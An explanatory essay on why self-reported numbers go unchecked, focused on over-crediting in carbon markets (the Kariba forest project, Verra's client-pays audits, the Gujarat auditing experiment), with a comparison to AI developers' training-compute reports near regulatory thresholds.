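# Markets where no party wants accurate numbers: carbon credits and compute reports

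## How a reported number can go unchecked

Markets and laws often rely on numbers that interested parties calculate about themselves. Carmakers, for example, measure the fuel economy of their own cars and report it to the government, and companies prepare their own accounts. Carbon credits and compute reports also depend on self-reported numbers. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has supposedly kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. A compute report is an AI developer's statement of how much calculation it used to train a model. California and the European Union have laws that use this amount to help decide which models carry extra duties.

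People have traded carbon credits for more than two decades, long enough for researchers to compare the reported figures with what the projects achieved. *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 16% of the credits issued to the projects studied represented real effects on emissions. The rest is over-crediting, meaning credits in excess of the tonnes a project avoided or removed. Compute reports are too new to have a comparable record, but the conditions that let carbon figures swell may be present there too, although a credit seller wants a high number and an AI developer near a legal threshold wants a low one.

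### How a carbon credit is made

A carbon credit starts with a developer, the firm or organisation that runs a project such as protecting a forest or handing out cleaner cookstoves. A registry sets the crediting rules, approves projects and issues credits. The developer picks a methodology, a set of calculation rules, from those the registry has approved. The largest registry is Verra, a non-profit in Washington, DC. Its projects supplied 64% of the credits that buyers used up in 2024, according to *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a paper for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S.

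The developer follows the methodology to estimate a baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project. Leaving aside deductions for risk, the number of credits is the baseline minus emissions with the project.

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

If the baseline is 500 hectares of forest cleared a year and loggers clear only 100, the project earns credits for the carbon in 400 hectares. A baseline of 900 hectares would double the credits, even though the same amount of forest would be left standing.

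An outside auditor (formally, a validation and verification body) checks the plan before the project gets approval. Later an auditor, possibly the same firm, checks the developer's monitoring reports. The registry then issues the credits, the developer sells them, and the buyer "retires" them, which takes them out of circulation and lets the buyer count the tonnes against its own emissions.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may bias the auditor's findings. The following sections call this arrangement a client-pays audit. The developer also pays the registry at every stage, including a fee for each credit issued. According to Ostfeld, these per-credit fees brought Verra $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue. Developers can also choose among methodologies and registries. Ostfeld cites a study of forest projects in which the same project could earn up to 14 times more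 credits under one methodology than under another.

No measurement can settle what the baseline should have been, because the baseline describes what would have happened without the project. The buyer doesn't find out later either, since a bad credit looks exactly like a good one in the buyer's accounts. Economists call such products credence goods. Delacote and colleagues compare them with a medical procedure whose necessity the patient cannot judge even afterwards, and note that reputation and competition often fail to keep quality high in such markets.

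### What a compute report is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The legal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. The total is therefore calculated by multiplying operations per second by time.

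training compute = number of chips × operations per second that each chip actually performs × seconds of running time

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties such as reporting or safety testing. Legislators like the measure because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate the figure before training begins. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, contained the first such threshold, and the European Union's AI Act followed in 2024. Here, "compute report" also covers a developer's private finding that its model falls below the threshold, which may never reach a regulator.

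Unlike a baseline, training compute is a fact about something that happened, and it leaves logs and electricity bills. But what to count is a matter of judgement, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large and varied body of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU's Act also counts activities such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer could therefore arrive at a low figure without altering its logs.

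### When interested parties bring out the truth

Courts hear a prosecutor and a defendant, and legislators hear rival lobbies, in the hope that the contest will bring out the facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1986) examines that hope with a mathematical model. In the model, a decision-maker must choose without knowing some fact, and parties who know it and care about her choice send her verifiable messages. Each message is a set of possible states of the world that must include the true one, a definition that *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) borrows. A party can therefore be vague or even say nothing, but it cannot say anything false. A petrol seller whose fuel has an octane rating of 85 may say "at least 70" but not "at least 90".

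A single seller whose goods are of low, medium or high quality always wants the buyer to think the quality is high. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that the buyer can still learn the true quality if she is sceptical and reads each claim in the way least favourable to the seller, so that "not more than 30% fat" means exactly 30%. If a high-quality seller says "medium or high", she assumes medium, so the seller does better to say "high". A medium-quality seller has the same reason to rule out "low". A low-quality seller gains nothing by being vague, so the buyer ends up fully informed. For this reason, Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition among parties may be unnecessary, provided the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want.

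Suppose the person relying on a reported number *x* is credulous and accepts it unless someone proves that the true value is *θ*. One party wants *x* to be high and another wants it to be low. If *x* is above *θ*, the party that prefers a low number gains by proving *θ*; if *x* is below *θ*, the other party does. One of them will therefore correct any false number, even though she never questions it herself. Each is an opposed party to the other, meaning that it loses when a number is wrong in the direction its reporter prefers.

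If both parties want the reported number *x* to be high, however, they will still quickly correct a number that is too low, but not one that is too high. Everyone who could prove the true value *θ* prefers the higher *x*. Adding ten more parties with the same preference would make no difference. Only the decision-maker's own scepticism can then bring the number down.

Later economists have tried removing the model's many assumptions one at a time. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, point out that informed parties in Milgrom and Roberts, as in most work since, all hold the same information. The model also makes lying impossible. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, allows lying at a cost that rises with the size of the lie, and finds that two opposed parties then misreport in every equilibrium. Equilibria in which the decision-maker always learns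 the truth exist only if she holds implausible beliefs. Opposed parties remain useful in this model because each tells the truth some of the time, and always when the true state is extreme enough. They are less dependable when the true state is close to the point where her decision would change.

The original model also assumes that proof is free. Kartik and colleagues add a cost of producing evidence. Each party then expects that another party's evidence will, on average, move the decision-maker towards the truth anyway, so it gains less from its own disclosure and discloses less. Adding a party, even one with opposed interests, can therefore leave the decision-maker worse informed overall. When hiding evidence costs money instead, the effect reverses, and each party discloses more when the others do. Their example of such a cost is the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator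 imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions under which sellers reveal everything unprompted, including that quality varies along a single well-defined dimension, that buyers will pay something for any improvement in it, and that they draw rational conclusions from a seller's silence. Buyers must also know what to be sceptical about. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) cites a result by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper that the argument for full disclosure no longer holds if buyers may be unaware of a relevant dimension. A buyer of carbon credits who has never heard of baselines is in that position.

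Real people are not sceptical enough about missing information, even in simple settings. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers did not infer that withheld news was bad unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers in carbon markets get no such feedback, so they may make the same mistake.

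### A three-part test

In the argument above, a false number is exposed because somebody prefers the truth, knows it and can prove it at no cost. Outside the model, any of these conditions may fail independently of the others, so readers should ask whether each one holds for any reported figure.

1. Does any party lose from the error?
2. Can that party see the error?
3. Can it act on the error at a cost below its gain?

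A party will check and challenge a number only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *L* is what correcting the number is worth to that party, *p* is the probability that a challenge succeeds, and *c* is the combined cost of checking and challenging. A party has a stake in accuracy when its gain from a true number, or its loss from a false one, is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Many parties lose from a false number without having a stake in this sense. If a million people share a loss of $1 million equally, each loses one dollar, which is far less than an expert would charge to check the number.

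All three answers have to be yes for the same party. A party that loses from the error but cannot see it does not help, nor does one that sees the error but does not mind it.

### A project that avoids 40,000 tonnes and reports 100,000

In this hypothetical example, a forest project avoids 40,000 tonnes of emissions, but its developer chooses a generous baseline and reports 100,000. The resulting credits sell for $10 each.

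The 60,000 surplus credits bring the developer $600,000 and the registry, which charges $0.20 a credit, an extra $12,000. The auditor earns the same fee whatever the number, but might lose the client by insisting on 40,000. The buyer pays $1 million and claims 100,000 tonnes at $10 each. Only 40,000 of those tonnes are real, so the buyer has paid $25 for each real one. If the developer needs the full $1 million to run the project, accurately counted credits would have to sell at $25, and offsetting 100,000 tonnes would cost the buyer $2.5 million. A buyer that cares more about the claim than about how many tonnes are real is therefore better off with the inflated number.

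Everyone who handles the number, including the decision-maker, does better when it is too high. A buyer of carbon credits gains nothing by learning that it holds only 40,000 tonnes. By contrast, Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical buyer wants the goods, so she would assume the lowest baseline the rules permit and pay accordingly.

Some buyers do care about accuracy, and they lose $600,000 on tonnes that do not exist. They can't detect the error because the baseline is hypothetical, the information needed to recalculate it is frequently missing from public documents, and the credit shows no sign of the error after purchase. Consistent with this, Delacote and colleagues report that credits from better-rated projects still often fetch no higher price, though this has improved in the past two years.

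Cheap inflated credits also hurt honest developers by undercutting them. An honest developer might sell 40,000 sound credits a year in a market of 100 million. Removing 60,000 false credits would cut supply by 0.06%. If the price rose in the same proportion, by about 0.6 cents, the developer would earn about $240 more. A study good enough to overturn a forest baseline might cost $50,000, far more than the developer would gain even if the challenge were certain to succeed.

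The largest loss falls on everyone else. Suppose the buyer emits 60,000 tonnes that it would otherwise have cut, and each tonne does $100 of damage. The total is $6 million, ten times what the developer gained, but less than a tenth of a cent for each person alive.

A registry has a reputation to protect, but it collects the $12,000 from this project now, while any damage from inflated credits would come years later. Ostfeld describes a sharp fall in demand after researchers and journalists exposed inflated credits, and such a fall directly reduces the income of a registry that depends on issuance fees. But a scandal hurts careful registries as well as careless ones, and a registry that tightened its rules alone would lose developers to competitors. Fear of embarrassment gives buyers little reason to check either, because they are embarrassed only if someone else checks the credits and exposes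 the problem.

### A developer just above a threshold

The same test applies to compute, except that the incentive is to report too little rather than too much. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting all training, and developers above it have duties that cost $2 million a year. An AI company has 25,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 10¹⁹ for the whole cluster. It spends 111 days on pre-training, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 12 days on synthetic data and fine-tuning, which adds 1.0 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. If the company reports only pre-training, it falls below the threshold and saves $2 million a year.

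In the forest project, every false tonne earned another $10, so the gain rose with the size of the overstatement. Here the company gains nothing by understating its figure until the figure falls below the threshold, when it gets the full benefit, and an understatement of 6% is enough. A developer at ten times the threshold would have to hide nine-tenths of its training. The risk of understatement is therefore greatest near the threshold, where Vaccari's opposed parties are also least reliable.

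A rival that counted honestly pays $2 million a year that this company avoids, and may lose some business as a result, but it can't see inside this company's data centre. The public loses whatever protection the duties would have given, a loss spread as thinly as the damage from the surplus tonnes. If the chips belong to a cloud company, that company knows how many ran and for how long, but it has billed for all 123 days and is paid the same whatever its customer tells the regulator. The party best placed to check the number may therefore not care whether it is right, whereas in the forest project the parties closest to the number wanted it wrong. The cases examine whether real contracts, laws and audits leave matters that way.

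The regulator is the only party whose job is to get an accurate number. If it treated every developer that files nothing as above the reporting threshold, it would be wrong about nearly all of them, because their models really are small. Kartik and colleagues model the same difficulty by supposing that some parties have no information to give. The decision-maker then can't assume the worst about everyone who stays silent, so parties with something to hide can stay silent too.

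## The Kariba forest project: who gained from each extra credit

The hypothetical developer avoided 40,000 tonnes and reported 100,000, which is two and a half times the true amount. The Kariba project in northern Zimbabwe reported avoiding 42 million tonnes, about three times what it had actually avoided.

Carbon Green Investments, owned by the Zimbabwean businessman Steve Wentzel, started the project in 2011 on about 800,000 hectares of woodland near Lake Kariba. As the developer, it paid for beekeeping, community gardens, clinics and fire control, hoping that local people would clear fewer trees. South Pole, a Swiss carbon trading firm, calculated how many credits the project could claim and sold them to companies including Volkswagen, Gucci and Nestlé. Verra issued the credits after auditors approved the reports.

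### A forecast that nobody had to check for ten years

Kariba used Verra's VM0009 methodology. The developer forecasts how much forest will disappear in a reference area, a stretch of unprotected land that resembles the project, and derives the baseline from that forecast. The developer must later compare the forecast with the actual forest loss there, as Verra explained when it published its findings on Kariba in September 2025. If the developer has received too many credits, it gets fewer in later years until it has made up the difference.

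South Pole first estimated that the project would earn about 52 million credits over its lifetime. Verra required an approved methodology, and the estimate rose to nearly 200 million under VM0009. The larger estimate relied on a forecast that 96% of the forest would eventually disappear. Ostfeld points out that Verra's rules did not require anyone to reassess the baseline for ten years, even after South Pole learned of major problems.

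Forest loss in the reference area stayed far below the forecast. Sylvera, which sells ratings of carbon credits, says in *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025) that as early as 2021 it had found the forecast overstated deforestation by 75–90%. illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, a defence of the project, attributes the error to the methodology, which tended to overestimate the baseline whenever a country's deforestation slowed for any reason after a project began. Such an error could therefore arise without anyone cheating.

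Verra suspended the project in October 2023 and published its count almost two years later.

| Kariba credits, by Verra's count | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified in total | 41,955,689 |
| Issued, so that holders could sell or use them | 26,822,953 |
| Verified but never issued | 10,083,263 |
| Placed in Verra's buffer pool, a reserve against fires and other losses | 5,049,473 |
| Excess among the issued credits | 15,220,520 |
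| Excess credits already used for offsetting | 10,321,531 |
| Excess credits not yet used | 4,898,989 |

The excess comes to 56.7% of the credits issued. South Pole's own analysts gave a higher figure in 2022, estimating that 27 million Kariba credits represented no real reductions. *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project*, an article on REDD-Monitor, a website critical of forest credits, criticizes Verra for never explaining why its figure was so much lower. The figures seem to differ because South Pole's analysts counted from all 42 million verified credits, while Verra counted only the excess among those it had issued. According to illuminem, the corrected calculation leaves 13.6 million tonnes of real reductions up to June 2021, of which 2 million belong in the buffer pool. Subtracting 13.6 million from 42 million gives 28.4 million unsupported credits,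 close to South Pole's estimate. Subtracting the 2 million from 13.6 million gives 11.6 million, which matches the number of issued credits left after Verra's deduction.

Buyers other than South Pole can have bought at most 24.3 million of the 26.8 million issued credits, because South Pole still held 2.5 million in September 2025. REDD-Monitor therefore slightly overstates sales when it describes all 26.8 million as sold. If the 4.9 million in the last row were the only unused credits, as Verra's wording implies, companies had used about 21.9 million against their own emissions.

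Outsiders can't repeat Verra's calculation. NewsDay's *Carbon cover up*, published in Zimbabwe, objects that Verra gave no evidence for its figures, and Carbon Green Investments has asked for the underlying data. The best support for Verra's count comes from South Pole, which had already reached a similar result despite having every reason to hope for more valid credits. Some rating agencies think the true excess is larger.

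### What the developer and the seller gained

By early 2023 South Pole had sold roughly 23 million Kariba credits for about €100 million, an average of a little over €4 each. It had said publicly that it kept 25% of the proceeds. Transparency International's *South Pole under fire for faulty credits claims* recounts that the share turned out to be 42% after Bloomberg pressed the company for details. At that average price and share, each additional million credits brought in about €4.3 million. South Pole kept €1.8 million of that, and the other €2.5 million went to Carbon Green Investments, partly for its own use and partly for the project.

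South Pole also traded on its own account. When carbon prices collapsed in the 2010s and the developer ran short of cash, South Pole bought about six million credits outright for around 50 cents each. The price later passed $15. South Pole earned the whole difference on these credits instead of a commission, and any it still held would lose value if anyone corrected the count. illuminem replies that South Pole kept the project alive when few others would buy, profited only briefly in 2021 and 2022, and then made one of its largest losses on Kariba. That may well be true, but more credits still brought in more money for as long as people were buying.

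Local communities had also been promised a share of the money, so they had no reason to want fewer credits. In 2014 a local councillor, Elmon Mudenda, told a workshop in Harare that residents had seen nothing tangible from the project. He was objecting to how the developer shared out the money, and fewer credits would have meant less money to share.

### Who knew about the gap

The evidence about South Pole is the most detailed. Christian Dannecker, one of its founders, told a reporter that he learned during the slump that forest loss in the reference area was far below the forecast. He said he saw no urgency because the ten-year check was still years away and there was no demand for the credits. After the ten years, the company's analysts produced their estimate of 27 million. Dirk Muench, then head of corporate investments, says that he and another executive urged the chief executive, Renat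 Heuberger, to stop selling, and that Heuberger refused, arguing that Verra had approved the credits. South Pole accepts that the conversation took place but disputes the timing. Journalists reported that the company sold more than three million further credits before it paused sales in November 2022.

South Pole denies doing anything improper. Its *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba* (2026) says that the company applied VM0009 correctly, and that the method would have corrected the excess if Verra had not allowed the project to leave the registry in 2024. In its September 2025 announcement, Verra attributed the excess to lower deforestation than forecast and did not accuse South Pole of misapplying the rules. The remaining dispute is whether a company that knows it has too many credits may keep selling them because the method will correct the excess later.

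Much less is known about the developer. Wentzel has said he is not an expert on forests, and he admitted there was "no paper trail" for the project's money. When Verra asked his company to compensate for the excess credits, the company replied that Verra itself had issued them after five separate audits, and that the company did not know why Verra had noticed nothing.

The developer's side paid the auditors, and Verra collected a fee on each credit it issued, so neither would have earned more by finding a smaller number. Verra has not accused the auditors of knowing about the gap. Verra's own position is harder to defend. In December 2022, a month after South Pole paused its sales, Verra certified another seven million Kariba credits. In January 2023, Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, reported that the project's figures for avoided emissions were wrong. When the New Yorker published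 a long investigation that October, Verra responded the next day that many of the details were new to it. REDD-Monitor accuses Verra of ignoring everything until that article appeared.

Verra later asked the auditors to re-examine three other allegations, about trophy hunting, the handling of money and the sharing of benefits with local people. They found no evidence that the project had broken Verra's rules. However, Verra stressed that they could only reassess the evidence from their original audits, because the project's withdrawal prevented them from gathering more. Their finding is therefore only weak evidence against the allegations.

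### Why the buyers did not check

A company that used 1,000 Kariba credits paid for about 430 tonnes of real emission reductions on average, but the shortfall didn't disrupt its business. A factory that ordered 1,000 tonnes of coal and received 430 would notice, because its furnaces would go out. Each credit gave the company what Delacote and colleagues call the right to make a claim about a tonne of emissions, so it could still claim all 1,000 tonnes. Jim Kohm, an enforcement official at the US Federal Trade Commission, observed in *Carbon Offsets* (2009) that people buy offsets "on faith", since they can't touch or feel them.

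Buyers kept the claim even after Verra's finding. Used credits remain valid in Verra's registry, including the 10.3 million excess ones, and South Pole has told past buyers that this should give them confidence. If the registry could cancel used credits and make buyers replace them, buyers would have had a much stronger reason to check the credits.

Companies also spent too little on credits to examine them closely. Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, studied 89 airlines, carmakers and oil and gas companies that together accounted for about a quarter of the credits used in 2022. easyJet spent the most relative to its capital expenditure, at 2.7%. Volkswagen spent at most 0.2%. That was still enough to cover half of the emissions from Volkswagen's own operations and the energy it bought, but only 1.1% of its emissions once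 suppliers and the driving of its cars are included.

Many of the companies also passed the cost on to their customers. Airlines offered credits to passengers at checkout, and oil and gas companies sold fuel as already offset. A traveller adding a few dollars to a fare was even less likely than the companies to investigate a forest in Zimbabwe.

Stolz and Probst found no significant difference between companies that used credits and those that did not in how fast they had cut emissions or how ambitious their targets were. They conclude that companies appear to buy credits mainly in response to outside pressure, to keep or restore their legitimacy. They infer these motives from spending and emissions in only three industries, but their conclusion fits what buyers chose.

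In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Trencher and colleagues examined those choices at the twenty companies that used the most credits between 2020 and 2023. Ostfeld reports their estimate that 87% of the credits were unlikely to deliver real or additional reductions. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the project. Delacote and colleagues report from the same study that many buyers paid more attention to the number of side benefits a project advertised, such as protecting wildlife or helping local communities, than to its verified effect on the climate.

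The 87% is a judgement about the credits' risk. It does not show that 87% of the tonnes were missing or that buyers wanted bad credits. Delacote and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether large companies preferred cheap credits or lacked good alternatives. There is no public evidence that Kariba's buyers knew of the excess before the end of 2022. Several, including Volkswagen, stopped buying the project's credits after the press reports, but they might have done so because they had been deceived or because their claims had become embarrassing.

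Some buyers worry about being caught with bad credits. *Embracing imperfection* (Cabiyo and Field, 2025) describes companies that investigate projects before buying, buy extra credits in case some are poor, or avoid making public claims. A buyer who investigates can avoid a bad project without telling anyone else about it. Buying extra credits gives more business to the sellers of inflated ones. Avoiding public claims protects the buyer's reputation but doesn't correct an inflated credit count.

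### Who exposed the problem

Except for staff inside South Pole, the people who made the error public earned nothing from the sale of Kariba credits. In November 2022, the forest ecologist Elias Ayrey wrote online that, based on NASA satellite images, the project was probably receiving more than 30 times the credits it deserved. South Pole paused its sales four days later. Follow the Money then obtained South Pole's own satellite analysis and a recording of a staff meeting, and journalists in Germany, Switzerland and the United States also reported on the story. Argus Media's *South Pole pulls plug on Kariba* (2023) reported that South Pole ended its contract with the developer on 27 October 2023, days after Verra began its investigation. Heuberger resigned within weeks.

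By Verra's count, the verified credits were about three times the real reductions. If that is right, Ayrey's estimate was much too high. But he was right that the number of credits was inflated, and he showed that an outsider could see this without visiting Zimbabwe. The people paid to handle the number had no reason to look for the error, and South Pole had no reason to stop when it found the error.

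Those who did act had other motives. Journalists gain readers and a reputation from a good investigation, whether credit prices rise or fall. Ayrey worked for a rating agency, whose ratings are worth buying only if some credits are bad. He had previously been chief scientist at Pachama, which both rates and sells credits, and he says in SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* that the need for quick returns led colleagues there to cut corners. Sylvera had a similar commercial reason to find faults in 2021. But rating agencies often share their assessments only with paying clients, and a client who avoids a project has no need to warn anyone else.

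Muench had less to gain. He filed an internal whistle-blower report and left South Pole in December 2022. The company replied that it had followed Verra's approved methodology, and it closed the case. Heuberger has accused him of inventing the controversy out of frustration at his old friends' success. Muench denies having leaked the recording. Whatever his motives, the documents that journalists obtained came from inside the firm that profited, and without them the public might have learned of the problem much later.

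### Why a shared interest in trust was not enough

Sellers of carbon credits arguably share an interest in accurate numbers, because they all depend on people believing in the credits, and a scandal hurts honest and dishonest sellers alike. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality, using the example of second-hand cars, where bad cars are known as lemons. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a credit backed by a real tonne and nothing for an empty one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the credits are empty, buyers will pay at most $15. An honest developer whose costs are $20 a tonne has to leave the market. The share of empty credits then rises, and the price falls again. Delacote and colleagues warn that this may happen in carbon markets, and Cabiyo and Field think a market with too many lemons is likely to fail.

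The events of 2023 support the argument up to a point. Ostfeld reports that the value of voluntary carbon trading fell from $1.9 billion in 2022 to $723 million in 2023, and that the average price of forest credits fell by 23%. This was partly because of bad press and partly because buyers were waiting for new guidance on quality and for registries to revise their rules. South Pole suffered along with everyone else. Distrust also led to some reform, as Verra replaced VM0009 with a stricter methodology.

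In Akerlof's market, the price falls because buyers care about quality and suspect it is poor. But the price of Kariba's credits rose from 50 cents to more than $15 after Dannecker learned that the forecast was wrong. Buyers wanted to claim that they had offset their emissions, and an inflated credit let them do so until the public found out it was inflated. The penalty for poor quality therefore depended on somebody exposing it, and anyone in the trade who did so would have brought on the penalty sooner.

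An honest developer selling 40,000 forest credits a year at $10 each would lose $92,000 a year if the price fell 23%. Exposing Kariba in 2021 might have helped cause that fall, and buyers would not necessarily have believed that the developer's own credits were better. Prices might have risen once the bad projects were gone, but every other honest developer would also have benefited, without paying for the investigation.

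Verra had the most to lose from a general collapse in trust, since most of the credits that companies use come from its registry. It could have afforded to study a single forest, but acting on the findings would have cost more, because Verra would have had to forgo fees on Kariba's credits and then explain why other projects were sound. *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting* (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025) notes that Verra has issued more than 450 million credits under four tropical forest methodologies in which researchers have found systematic excess crediting. An early finding against Kariba might have saved trust in the long run, but it would have immediately raised doubts about those credits.

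The developer could withdraw the project rather than make up for its excess credits. By illuminem's figures, Kariba actually avoided about 1.4 million tonnes a year. At that rate, making up for 15.2 million excess credits would have taken roughly eleven years, during which the project would have had to pay its staff and auditors with no new credits to sell. Instead, Carbon Green Investments withdrew it from the registry in 2024. Badgley and colleagues argue that the right to withdraw gives any developer a reason to collect too many credits early and leave when the correction falls due. They give Kariba as their example, though they note that Carbon Green Investments withdrew it amid the fallout from the press reports.

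In October 2023 Verra said it could require compensation from the developer if it found excess credits. By September 2025 it could only ask Carbon Green Investments to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them. It also invited holders of unused excess credits to give them up, and South Pole offered its 2.5 million. Replacing the 10.3 million that companies had already used would cost about $37 million at $3.60 each, the price of the lowest-rated forest credits. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets at the start of 2025, and it could not suspend Carbon Green Investments' account because the company no longer had one.

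## Auditors paid by those they check: Verra's projects and Gujarat's factories

Four auditing firms approved Kariba's figures, and all four were still auditing carbon projects in 2025, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*. Verra could fix the problem by removing those firms from its list of approved auditors if they were unusually careless, but replacing them would make little difference if almost any auditor would have approved the same figures.

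Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They published their findings in an editorial in *Science* and in a longer report. *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reprints a long extract from the editorial.

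### Who audited 95 bad projects

Giles and Coglianese looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects that had claimed far too many credits, according to either peer-reviewed research or the registry itself. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice to cut methane, or handed out cookstoves. Of the 33 auditors on Verra's list at the end of 2024, 21 had worked on at least one of the 95 projects. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, the longer report covers 305 audits, or about three per project.

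The paper deliberately samples bad projects to find out whether one or two firms were behind the failures. The sample can't show how common over-crediting is, as the paper acknowledges. It also can't show how often auditors catch it, because a project must pass an audit before it can sell credits, so any project an auditor rejected would be missing from the sample.

The study also can't show that the payment caused the approvals. The developers of all 95 projects chose and paid their own auditors, so there are no audits under a different arrangement to compare. Giles and Coglianese base that link on earlier research into two separate problems with client-pays audits.

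### Fear and honest bias

Auditors compete for developers' business, and developers prefer auditors who approve their numbers, so an auditor who refuses credits may lose the client. Giles told Drilled that no firm could tell a developer that 80% of its credits were undeserved and expect anyone to hire it again. Everyone in the business knows this, so nobody has to threaten the auditor.

The other problem, which psychologists call self-serving bias, affects auditors who have no such fear. People tend to judge uncertain evidence in favour of their own side, usually without noticing. In the Kleinman Center podcast, Giles describes laboratory experiments in which researchers asked auditors to imagine representing the seller in a made-up transaction. The auditors leaned towards the seller's view even though they had nothing to gain. In another experiment, researchers hoped to make auditors more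 careful by requiring them to explain their reasoning to a small board, but the auditors became more biased.

Fines or surprise inspections may deter an auditor who knowingly approves a false number, but they do much less to correct one who sincerely believes it. Carbon audits leave a lot of room for sincere mistakes. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles says she counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. If each of 100 judgments raised the number of credits by 1%, together they would multiply it by 2.7, even though each would look reasonable on its own.

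Some approvals are hard to explain as honest judgment. Giles and Coglianese describe an auditor who accepted a fire risk rating of zero for a forest project after seeing unattended fires all over the site. A lower risk rating generally leaves the developer with more credits to sell, because fewer go into the registry's buffer pool.

Verra's staff review each audit before issuing credits, so they could correct a lenient one, but Verra would lose its fee on every credit it refused. Giles and Coglianese cite research suggesting that more than 80% of credits may not represent real reductions, though Verra disputes research of this kind. If Verra had refused 80% of the credits it issued in 2023, its issuance fees would have fallen from $23 million to $4.6 million. Verra has sometimes acted against its short-term interest, for example by rejecting rice projects and suspending their auditors, but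 routinely refusing most credits would be much harder.

### How Verra and the auditors replied

Verra responded five days after the editorial came out. Its *Beyond the Headlines* points out that the 95 projects are less than 4% of the 2,485 Verra had registered, and that four auditors carried out most of the faulty validations (audits of a project's plan). This is compatible with the finding about 21 auditors, because that count includes any firm that audited even one bad project. The evidence rules out a problem confined to one or two firms, but a handful may still be responsible for much of it.

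Verra also gives a different explanation for each group of projects. The cookstove projects belonged to C-Quest Capital, which in June 2024 disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive, and federal authorities later brought criminal charges. Verra accepts that some auditors of the rice projects performed badly, and it suspended four that had worked on 37 projects. It acknowledges that its older methodologies for forest projects needed replacing, but says the research Giles and Coglianese cite does not attribute the problems to the auditors.

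REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints the authors' answer. They say it doesn't matter why the projects received too many credits, because the credits were undeserved and the auditors approved them anyway. That is a fair reply to anyone who advertises auditors as a guarantee, but the cause matters for deciding how to improve audits. An auditor with no ties to the developer might have noticed that people weren't using their cookstoves. But if a forest methodology allowed an inflated forecast, that auditor would have had to approve it too.

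The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), which represents the auditors, also said their job is limited to checking whether a project follows the methodology and the registry's rules. The registry, it said, is responsible for issuing the credits. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist, agrees that the job is narrow, and told Drilled that an audit is "effectively window dressing" when the methodology is weak.

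IAVVB also accused Giles and Coglianese of "misrepresentation through selective sampling". They replied that they had explicitly said the sample was not representative. They also noted that registries and sellers tell buyers that audits ensure the climate benefits are real, which is very different from how auditors describe their own job. A buyer who hears this has less reason to investigate, but IAVVB's own account suggests that nobody has carried out the check the buyer is relying on.

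Verra's main defence of this payment arrangement is that the party seeking a certificate pays for the audit in almost every industry. It argues that what matters is oversight. Since 2024 it has scored auditors on their performance. It publishes a summary of the results and can suspend auditors that do badly. Giles and Coglianese answer that a registry whose income rises with each credit has its own conflict of interest when it oversees auditors.

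Isometric, a smaller registry, chooses and pays the auditors itself, and it charges the buyers of credits instead of the developers. This removes the developer's hold over the auditor. Giles sees this arrangement less as a solution than as an admission by insiders that the conflict of interest is real. Buyers may want plenty of cheap credits, so a registry that depends on them could still face pressure to be generous.

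### Factories that hired their own inspectors

More than a decade earlier, researchers had tested another answer to Verra's question in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes their two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories likely to cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the Board. The Board could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off. The factory therefore wanted low readings, above all ones below the legal limit. An AI developer near a compute threshold has the same kind of incentive.

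The scheme's written safeguards look strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The Board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But the Board barely looked at the reports, because it assumed they were unreliable.

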